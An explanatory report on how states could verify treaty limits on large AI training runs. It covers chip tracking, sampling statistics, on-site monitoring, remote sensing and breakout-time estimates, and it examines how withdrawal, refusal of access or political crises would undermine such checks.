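# Verifying large AI computing projects through changes of government and political crises

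## What is being verified, and how can politics undo it?

Compute verification is a proposed way for states to check one another's work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means both the processing capacity used to train or run AI systems and the amount of calculation done with it. Under such a scheme, governments would agree to limit or declare their largest AI projects and let others examine the chips, buildings and records used for them.

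No known treaty provides for inspections of this kind. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. Neither report mentions inspectors.

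Technical researchers are fairly hopeful that the checks can work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, where they say the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing. But a check that works when an agreement is signed may not work after an election, a coup or a war, and better sensors do not solve that problem.

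### Why compute

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these as things a regulator might control and finds compute much easier to control than the others. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and nobody can recall it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip is a physical object that its holder can unplug, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas no comparable measure exists for a researcher's talent.

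Few companies can make the chips. ASML is the only company that builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

The projects are also very large. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research group that tracks AI hardware, had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power capacity for its computers in November. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch's researchers get such figures from satellite images, building permits and company statements, sometimes working backwards from visible cooling equipment. They estimate that about 80% of their figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the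 true value. A related Epoch dataset covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch is a small organisation with no inspection rights, so its work is decent evidence that the big sites can be counted.

The count of frontier AI chips is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million worldwide. Epoch's site catalogue, which deliberately focuses on large, visible facilities, accounts for 15% of them. Sales and company records link 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further tracing.

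How much that matters depends on how small a dangerous project can be. Size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, meaning hardware with the same computing power as one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW and need cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. So satellites find the large sites but miss the small ones. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, as they admit, and assumes that nobody is hiding anything. They do not think anyone can rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its builders are determined to conceal it. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also worry that training could be spread over many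 smaller clusters.

Verification starts with finding the data centres, but even a perfect map of them would not show what their chips are being used for, which is the main question. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are answering customers' questions or producing a new model. Most chips used for the first job can also do the second, according to the *Summary* of the verification literature by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to prevent the building of very powerful AI.

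### Training runs, thresholds and weights

A *training run* is the calculation that produces an AI model from data. The computer processes the data and adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the final weights can run the model.

A *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, is one basic arithmetic operation, and the size of a run is its total FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. The total is speed multiplied by time, so a smaller site can reach the same total by running for longer.

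A *FLOP threshold* is a total number of computing operations above which some duty begins. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total along with the original run. A developer comes under the law once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so the duty applies before the model is finished. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Proposals for international agreements vary far more widely. Koopmanschap and Barten found four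 that name a level above which training would be forbidden outright, and the levels run from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold range.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an agreement would ideally ban dangerous AI development, but people understand the dangers too poorly to write that rule, so large training runs serve as a proxy. The proxy is imperfect, and any fixed threshold for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run becomes outdated. As hardware gets cheaper, more models cross the threshold, and Epoch AI concludes from its projections that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of them or raise the threshold. Better algorithms, however, let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Any long-lived agreement therefore needs somebody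 with the authority to change it, and each change gives governments a chance to renegotiate the agreement.

The weights pose a different problem. Producing them takes an industrial site weeks or months, but running a copy takes relatively little compute, as Sastry and colleagues stress, and thieves or insiders can steal one. An agreement based on compute has to detect the training run while it is happening, because the stage that is easy to see and count ends when training does.

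### The reference case

A hypothetical treaty requires each of two rival states, A and B, to declare in advance every training run above 10^26 FLOP. B has one *declared site*, meaning a facility it has reported and opened to agreed checks. The site holds 100,000 H100-class chips.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a very similar arrangement between the United States and China. Runs above the threshold stay legal as long as the state declares them and allows monitoring. The arrangement gives each side warning, which is a weaker bargain than a cap on capability but probably an easier one to reach. Daley assumes that both governments want it. A state that expected a lasting and decisive advantage from getting ahead would have little reason to join or remain in the agreement.

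The site is mid-sized by today's standards. At 10 MW per 10,000 chips, it would draw about 100 MW. Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, held the world record for data centre computing capacity in September 2024, according to Epoch AI; by late May 2026 the record was about 760,000. Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China is similar in size to B's, at roughly 130,000. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second and the site achieves 40% of that in practice, B could cross the threshold in about a month.

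### Monitoring, verification, enforcement

Suppose meters at B's site show a steady 100 MW for five weeks. Collecting that reading is *monitoring*. *Verification* adds a judgment, based on the reading, the chip inventory and the site's logs, about whether B made an undeclared run. *Enforcement* is whatever follows a finding of breach, from extra inspections to a cut in trade.

The middle step is largely political, though it looks technical. Daley recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a government's judgement, not a seismologist's, of how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty the two powers signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed the inspections.

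That judgement can change even if the instruments do not. A new leadership in A may decide that evidence its predecessor called adequate is worthless. A can therefore break the arrangement too, even if B has not touched any chips. The cases below assume that B breaks it, but only for simplicity.

### Five kinds of reversal

A *reversal* occurs when a state stops keeping a commitment, openly or in secret, or refuses the checks on it. In the reference case, this can happen in at least five ways.

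1. *Lawful withdrawal.* B uses the treaty's exit clause, gives notice, waits out the period and leaves, as the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The inspectors go home. B has broken no promise, and A knows the date in advance.
2. *Refusal of access.* B remains a party and may go on filing declarations, but it turns inspectors away or switches off the cameras, citing security or some grievance against A. A loses evidence and gains proof of nothing. It still has *national technical means*, its own satellites and other sensors, but these show that the site is drawing power and not what the power is for.
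3. *Secret cheating.* Everything appears normal. B makes the run at a site it never declared, or splits it among small clusters, or makes it at the declared site under a false description. (Baker and colleagues suggest that a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations ought to raise eyebrows.) Of the five, this is the one where A's knowledge depends entirely on detection.
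4. *Loss of state control.* War or collapse leaves B's government unable to command its own site. "Reversal" is a slightly strained word here, since nobody in authority has decided anything. A faction may seize the building, or the operators may work for whoever pays them. The chips are bulky and useless without a large power supply. The weights of any model stored there fit on a few drives.
5. *Cancellation of the domestic rule.* Treaties bind states, and companies run most of the data centres. In Daley's design national law therefore obliges laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep tamper-evident records. If B repeals that law, the company that runs the site no longer has to keep them. B is still a party to the treaty and may sincerely say so, while the evidence dries up at its source.

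These can occur together. A state that is cheating has a motive to refuse access, and a state that has cancelled its domestic rule may have no records to show even if it wants to. In each case, restoring verification does not remove the weights of a model trained in the meantime. If B shuts A out for two months, makes its run and then invites the inspectors back, they will find all 100,000 chips in their racks, but the model will already exist. Daley observes that A gets no warning if it discovers a prohibited run only after B has trained and copied the model.

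### Who is in charge of B

None of the five requires a new government. Three political situations are worth keeping apart, because loose talk of "instability" blurs them.

In a *change of government*, new leaders take office under the same constitution, as when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. In a *regime change*, one political system replaces another, as when the 1979 revolution turned Iran from a monarchy into an Islamic republic. In a *crisis under the same leader*, the leadership stays in office but its calculations change. Vladimir Putin was president both when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and when he suspended Russia's participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, a year later.

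A reasonable guess is that each situation favours different reversals. An elected successor inherits working ministries and courts, so it can lawfully invoke the exit clause or repeal the domestic rule. Revolution and civil war make it unclear who physically controls the site. A leader in a crisis can refuse access overnight, without passing a law or giving notice. These are tendencies at most, since an elected government can also cheat and a revolutionary one may honour every treaty it inherits.

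A new government can also reveal more than the old one did. In 2011, Libya's transitional authorities declared chemical weapons that Muammar Gaddafi had hidden from inspectors. In the reference case, B's new leaders might disclose a second site, hand over the true logs of past runs, or admit that a model exists which their predecessors never declared. They might do so to discredit those predecessors or win relief from sanctions. The disclosure would be welcome to A but also awkward, because it would show that A's earlier verification had failed. A would then need the old chip inventories and site records, including those that turned out to be false, to judge whether the new account is complete.

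## How would inspectors check a large AI project that cooperates?

Inspectors can compile chip inventories and site records only while B lets them in. Suppose for now that B admits A's inspectors to its 100,000-chip site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides their task into four questions: whether B's account of its work is true, whether that work complies with the treaty, whether the site also did undeclared work, and whether B has another cluster elsewhere. If B cheats, it will choose the check that is easiest to beat, so A's chance of catching B is roughly its chance of doing so with the weakest of the four checks.

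Nobody can check a chip's work without knowing that the chip exists, so an inspectorate would begin with a list.

### The declaration

B files two declarations. One lists each chip's identifier, owner and location, and B amends it whenever it sells or moves a chip. The other lists which jobs ran, on which chips and when. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that states could set up a chip registry in under a year. They would also consider registering some data centres that hold no AI chips, since an owner could convert them later. A possible cut-off is 1 MW, enough power for about 1,000 H100s.

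A declaration is useful because it commits B to specific claims that inspectors can test, but it doesn't prove those claims. For example, inspectors can report a chip missing from a rack only if B has declared that the chip is there.

An enemy could use the declared chip list to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The declared record of use is much more sensitive. To support the later checks, it has to include model weights, training data and code, which are more or less everything a rival would want to steal. B would therefore keep the record encrypted and open it only inside a facility that both sides trust.

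### From the factory to the rack

B's list covers only the chips B admits to having. A can check it against a separate count from a *chain of custody*, in which each firm that handles a chip records when it received the chip, where it stored it and who took it next. Inspectors audit the stock at the fabrication plants, then follow a random sample of chips to the data centre and eventually to destruction.

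Inspecting the production of new chips looks manageable because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart think inspections there could start within a year. Inspections would mostly expose commercial secrets, such as production capacity and customer lists, though inspectors who examine chip designs would see more.

Chips that manufacturers sold before tracking began are a harder problem. Inspectors would have to work out who owns millions of them from sales records, visits and tips, and a determined owner could hide some. A chip gives off no radiation and looks like any other computer part from a distance. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because smaller data centres are easy to hide, though they say a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

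### Counting a sample

At the site, the inspectors have to confirm that the listed chips are there. Opening every server would take a long time and disrupt B's work, so they check a random sample. Checking a few hundred chips is enough to draw useful conclusions about a total of 100,000.

Let $N$ be the number of chips on B's list, $m$ the number that are actually missing, and $n$ the number that the inspectors pick at random and go to look at. The probability that every chip they pick is present, so that they notice nothing, is

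$$P(\text{notice nothing}) = \frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx \left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

The fraction is the number of possible samples in which every chip is present, divided by the number of all possible samples. The approximation holds when the sample is a small part of the total.

Suppose B has secretly moved 1,000 chips, or 1%, and the inspectors check 300. Each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip present. The chance that all 300 are present is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If they find none missing, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the chips are missing. For $n$ clean checks, this bound is roughly $3/n$, so 300 checks give 1% and 500 give 0.6%.

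Whether 1% is good enough depends on what B could do with the missing chips. The last column below again assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

| Chips missing | Chance that 300 checks reveal a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Time the missing chips need to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 29 | About 9.5 months |
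| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 | About 8 years |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 | About 80 years |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 | About 8,000 years |

For this treaty, a sample of 300 is plenty, because inspectors would almost certainly notice a theft large enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations within a year. With a lower threshold, a theft they would probably miss could matter. At 10^24 operations, the lowest threshold in the published proposals for a ban, 1,000 missing chips could complete a run in a month.

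The calculation also assumes that an honest site has no missing chips, but at real sites some chips fail and are removed for repair. Suppose 0.5% are legitimately absent at any time, and B removes another 1%. A single empty slot is then weak evidence of cheating. If the inspectors raise the alarm only when four or more of their 300 chips are absent, they will catch B about two times in three and wrongly accuse an honest operator about one time in 15. Good repair records would improve these odds, since inspectors could ask to see the missing chips on the repair bench.

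B could also evade the sample check by installing chips that were never on the list, so inspectors should also pick rack positions at random and check that the chips there are listed. Or B could put a counterfeit in the slot, which Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers will not stop a state from doing. A stronger identifier would be a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, or a pattern of tiny manufacturing irregularities that nobody can copy. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart do not know how well it would resist a government with physical access.

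### Seals and cameras

A chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit. B could borrow chips from another site to fill the racks and return them a week later, unless something monitors the building between visits.

Scher and Thiergart propose cameras aimed at the chips, tamper-evident seals on the equipment, and joint monitoring of every gate through which hardware enters or leaves. American and Soviet inspectors monitored gates in a similar way under the START nuclear treaty. Data centres already have fences and cameras, so the main change would be letting foreigners install their own cameras or see the existing footage. Scher and Thiergart estimate that gate monitoring would take less than two years to set up. MIRI's newer *Summary* makes the stronger claim that states could begin physical inspections and camera monitoring almost immediately with current technology.

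The inspectors learn from all this whether hardware has moved and whether anyone has opened it. A seal does not prevent tampering, and it is useful only if somebody checks it. Inspectors can also compare the site with its plans during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants, to rule out a hidden room full of servers. B reveals the layout and routines of its building but none of its code. To limit what else the inspectors see, B can have its own staff accompany them, which was normal practice in nuclear arms control. Scher and Thiergart advise states to keep AI sites away from military bases for the same reason.

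### Finding out what the chips did

Checking how chips are used is much harder than counting them, because training a model and answering a customer's question use the same basic arithmetic. Even if all 100,000 chips are present and nobody has tampered with them, the project could have used them to train an undeclared model last month.

The most direct source would be a log that the chip itself keeps and signs. Many chips have a security feature called *secure boot*, which is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record what code and data the chip used and sign the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Some designs also let a chip block unapproved work. The log would give inspectors a more complete view than any outside measurement, provided B has not broken the chip's security.

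Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand attacks by a state that owns them. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had put through a demanding certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting computations. A state could spend far more on an attack than any student. Fixing a hardware flaw usually requires a new chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

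Another option is to use devices outside the chip. A *network tap* sits on the cables between servers and copies some of the traffic, which inspectors can compare with what the declared job should have produced. A single tap copying around 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it has to keep a random sample. Making the comparison is an unsolved research problem. Inspectors can't use encrypted traffic unless B shares the keys, and B has good reason to worry that a foreign device on its cables is there for spying or sabotage. Both sides would need to agree on a simple design and take some of the devices apart to check that they match it.

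A cruder method could be ready sooner. When thousands of chips train one model together, they must constantly exchange *gradients*, the corrections each group of chips calculates from its share of the data. A model that answers questions in text needs far less traffic between groups, so slow connections between them would hinder training much more. Inspectors could have B divide its machines into about 780 pods of, say, 128 chips each, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. They would check the cabling and leave cameras on it, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method could be ready in less than a year and consider it one of the most promising options if states need verification soon.

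Slow links suit a ban on large training runs better than they suit the treaty in the reference case, which permits such runs after a declaration. B could accept them only on machines reserved for serving users, and they might prevent those machines from handling images and video. Researchers also keep finding ways to train with less communication, so slow links may become less effective at preventing training.

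Inspectors could also read the code briefly, record the power draw and traffic of permitted jobs, and then watch only for departures from that pattern. Without such a baseline, B could disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower, a slowdown that a government could easily accept.

### Repeating part of the work

The logs and taps provide an account of what the site did. Under the proposal, inspectors would test that account by rerunning some of the computations.

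While a declared run is under way, B saves the model's weights at intervals, along with the data, settings and random numbers used between saves. The inspectors later choose a few intervals at random. A separate data centre loads the weights from the start of each chosen interval, repeats the calculation and reports only whether the result matches the weights that B saved at the end.

A match shows that the record is consistent, but B might still be able to fabricate a record that passes without doing the work. Researchers have proposed further tests against fabrication, but Baker and colleagues are unsure which would be enough. Scher and Thiergart expect the technique to take one to five years.

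The data centre must satisfy two governments, A and B, that distrust each other. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, A supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. B controls the rooms around them, where it searches people on their way out, blocks radio signals and limits how much data can leave, so it can trust that its model stays inside. A neutral country could host the centre. If the governments cannot wait for such a centre, inspectors could read B's code on site. That needs no new technology, but B would reveal its most valuable secrets to a rival.

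Even if inspectors verify the declared run perfectly, the site could have made another one. To check, they add up all the work they have confirmed and see whether the site's remaining capacity is large enough to hide a violation. B's site can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. An undeclared run of 10^26 would use about 8% of that, so the inspectors must account for at least 92%.

The sampling formula applies here too. If 8% of the year's records are false, 36 random re-runs have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors must also recognise a false record when they check it, which is harder than choosing the sample.

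Inspectors must also account for calculations that chips often repeat during training to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations in theory may therefore take 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors accepted a gap of that size across the whole site, they would have only B's word for what a third of the site's work was. B could use that third to reach 10^26 operations in about three months.

### Asking the staff

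Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical paper for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the paper for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

An inspectorate could interview some of the project's employees and offer the rest a protected way to report a breach. Employees would need to see what their employer has declared in order to recognise a false declaration. Regular face-to-face meetings with inspectors would make it harder for the state to single out an employee who asked for one. Scher and Thiergart also propose guaranteeing asylum for people who report and holding interviews in neutral places, and they estimate that the interview and reporting programmes could both be running within a year. Inspectors would keep to an agreed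 list of narrow questions to reduce the risk that engineers reveal trade secrets when confirming a violation.

Nobody knows how well interviews would work on a government that expects them. B could confine a secret run to a few loyal and closely watched people. AI systems are also taking over more of the engineering, so fewer people may need to keep quiet. Interviews still support the technical checks, because someone has to extract the chip's key or swap the hardware, and that person might talk.

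### How soon could this be ready?

The three main reports on these methods sound more optimistic than their details justify, at least for a treaty like the one in the reference case.

Scher and Thiergart examine how to verify where chips are, whether known chips are taking part in a large training run, and whether the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. Most of the estimates above are theirs, and they have low confidence in most of those. For their figures, they assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They also assume that the opponent is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice if inspectors get enough access, but the great majority of the methods still need years of research.

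In a working paper for the research organisation RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so that the system would still work if one failed. The paper covers projects that run thousands of chips for months, a threshold B's site easily meets. It gives no date for when the whole system would be ready. Baker and colleagues say that the methods that rely on people need little preparation, but that a state will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress.

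Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. They consider agreements to share knowledge about risks or to pool resources for a common project verifiable today. They find that rules on what data centres compute, the type of agreement that A and B have, can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a data centre that both sides have verified.

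They try to make that conclusion robust by making four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. These are sensible concerns, but they don't include a host that stops cooperating. Scher and Thiergart also leave withdrawal and enforcement outside their scope. All three reports are mainly about whether B can fool inspectors it has let in.

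Practical trials have covered only small parts of this. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, in which they ran safety tests on protected hardware without exposing each other's data. Baker and colleagues expect that such hardware could be hacked, and a pilot among willing partners is weak evidence of how well it would resist a hostile state. MIRI's 2026 summary still treats secure chips and trusted computing facilities as subjects for research. MIRI also notes that the market for chips designed to run finished models has been growing since 2024. States might hope to exempt these chips from inspection, but MIRI thinks a determined government might manage to train models on them.

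### The day consent ends

Now suppose B tells the inspectors to leave. Each method fails in its own way, and A does not lose everything at once.

| Method | What stops that day | What A still has |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration and chip list | B files no more updates, and A can no longer test the old entries | The last list, which becomes less accurate with every delivery |
| Chain of custody | Inspectors can no longer follow chips inside B | Production and export records from other countries, if those countries still cooperate |
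| Counting, seals and cameras | Visits end, the pictures stop and nobody can examine the seals | The last count and the earlier footage |
| Chip logs and network taps | B can withhold new logs and unplug the taps | Any records that have already left the site |
| Limits on network speed | B can replace the slow links with fast ones | A record of how the network was arranged |
| Re-running samples | B sends no more material to the trusted data centre | The results of earlier checks, and perhaps the building |
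| Interviews and protected reporting | Scheduled meetings end and staff lose their legal protection | People who have left the country, and anyone willing to take the risk of making contact |

Chain of custody holds up best, because much of it happens outside B. If B imports its chips, A and its partners can keep counting new shipments. That would slow an expansion of the site but would not affect the 100,000 chips already there. If B makes its own chips, A loses this check as well.

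For everything else, the date of the last good evidence matters more than the date B shuts the inspectors out. B needs about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors come every three months and there is no reliable monitoring between visits, B could start a run the day after they leave, finish it, and still have about two months to decide whether to let them back in.

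## How much warning would others get if a state stopped cooperating?

Once state B has sent the inspectors home, state A has to watch the site from outside. It can still see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and may hear from some of the staff, but it can't see which calculation the chips are running. Whether A gets a useful warning depends on how quickly it can reach a decision from this evidence and how quickly B can finish a training run.

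In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) set a sensible standard for warnings. A warning should arrive before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and a violation should be very likely to trigger one. They list five methods that need little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

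### What satellites can see

A modern AI data centre looks different from a warehouse mainly because of the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. They base their power estimates on the number and size of the fans.

B's 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 MW alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network switches, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). That is 50% more than the round figure of 100 MW in the reference case. Given Epoch's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, A might estimate that the site has anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000 chips.

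The best evidence on detection rates comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This cut-off fits the earlier point about unusual cooling equipment, because large cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, they serve 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres but only 3% of smaller ones. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, which puts it in the smaller group.

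This is one test, and it doesn't show how well the classifier would find a disguised site. A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, and a search of a whole country might wrongly flag many factories.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or following activity inside finished ones, but much better suited to tracking construction. Builders clear land, pour foundations, raise steel and install cooling equipment over many months. Photographs can also expose a false claim. On 21 April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

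Even a patient public search misses much of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. Epoch's analysts estimate that their catalogue covered 45% of it by 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. (Koopmanschap and Barten's lower figure of 15%, from July, counts chips rather than capacity.) Epoch finds many of its sites through news reports and company announcements, and B would not publicise a secret site.

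Outsiders may be able to detect the construction of an underground site from the work around it. Defense One (2021) reported that analysts at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, could not see the centrifuge hall that Iran was building inside a mountain at Natanz. They tracked the construction workers around it instead, and judged that Iran was perhaps 18 to 24 months from finishing. Analysts would have much less to track once an underground computing site was finished and its chips were installed.

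### Heat and electricity

Thermal cameras can add evidence that a site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. Heat is evidence that machines are working, but many kinds of work produce it. The Rockdale site, for example, belongs to a bitcoin mining company.

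Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding hidden sites, because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. But calculations by Teague and colleagues suggest that the sea could mask it. If B put 100,000 H100s in pods on the seabed about 35 metres down, a current of about 0.17 metres per second would be enough to keep the warming at the surface within natural variation. In calm water, the surface could warm by 0.7 °C or more. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres, so they would usually have to be inside B's territorial waters.

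Nobody has tested these rough calculations on an underwater site of that size. Teague and colleagues doubt that B would choose the seabed, and expect that chips would be easier to hide underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables B would need, so A could watch the fleet.

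Electricity records might expose a disguised data centre, because it draws a high, steady load while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. But Bitcoin mines also draw a steady load, and the US government has identified 137 of them with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A would need the utility's cooperation or a spy with access to its records, and B could avoid the grid by putting its chips inside a power station.

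With good energy data, A could estimate how many operations the site performed in total. That would set an upper limit on the size of any secret run, but A still wouldn't know whether B had carried one out.

### Paper trails and people

Customs and financial records can reveal chips on their way to B. Wasil and colleagues would look for a surge in imports far beyond what the declared sites need, or for unusually large payments to chipmakers. B could avoid detection by paying through shell companies, using older chips or making its own. These records also mainly help A notice B adding chips, and B already has its 100,000.

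Public documents reveal more in some countries than in others. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and analysts at Epoch AI use those permits to check their power estimates. The analysts still often can't tell who is using a site. Epoch's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a data centre in Nebraska, lists Google as the owner and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as "speculative". A government that has just expelled inspectors can also stop publishing permits.

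A defector could tell A what the chips were computing, which no satellite can detect. Nuclear inspectors already depend on secret sources to find undeclared facilities. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they combine voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with their own limited information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a programme to pay people who report secret AI projects, modelled on one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission's programme offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

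A can't count on an informant coming forward within a month. Even if one does, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that third parties find it hard to check the work of national intelligence agencies. A may have to persuade its allies without being able to show them its evidence.

### How long B needs

*Breakout time* is the time B needs, once it stops complying, to obtain what the agreement was meant to prevent. Here, that means completing an undeclared run of 10^26 operations. Let $C$ be the size of the run, $N$ the number of chips, $r$ the peak speed of each chip and $u$ the *utilisation*, the share of that speed the site achieves in practice. Then

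$$T_{\text{breakout}} = \frac{C}{N \, r \, u}.$$

B's site has the reference case's 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the site performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and needs 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

In 90 days it could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, enough for three such runs. If the treaty lets B leave on 90 days' notice, the notice period protects A only while the inspectors stay. If B shuts them out on the day it gives notice, it could finish all three runs before its withdrawal takes legal effect.

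B would need only 15 days, rather than 29, if it trained with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation. A chip works faster when it stores each number with fewer bits. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use the 8-bit format.

Newer chips shorten the time further. Google's Omaha site, which uses several generations of the company's own chips, has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is about 4.5 times the computing capacity with two-thirds more power. An outsider who judged the site only by its cooling equipment would miss most of the increase in computing capacity.

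The table applies the formula to these sites, with 40% utilisation throughout.

| Site | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Total in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| B's 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 29 days | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| B's 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 15 days | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Google Omaha in 2026, 8-bit | 7 days | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Google Omaha as projected for 2028, 8-bit | 39 hours | 5.6 × 10^27 |
| A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, 16-bit | 9.5 months | 3.1 × 10^25 |

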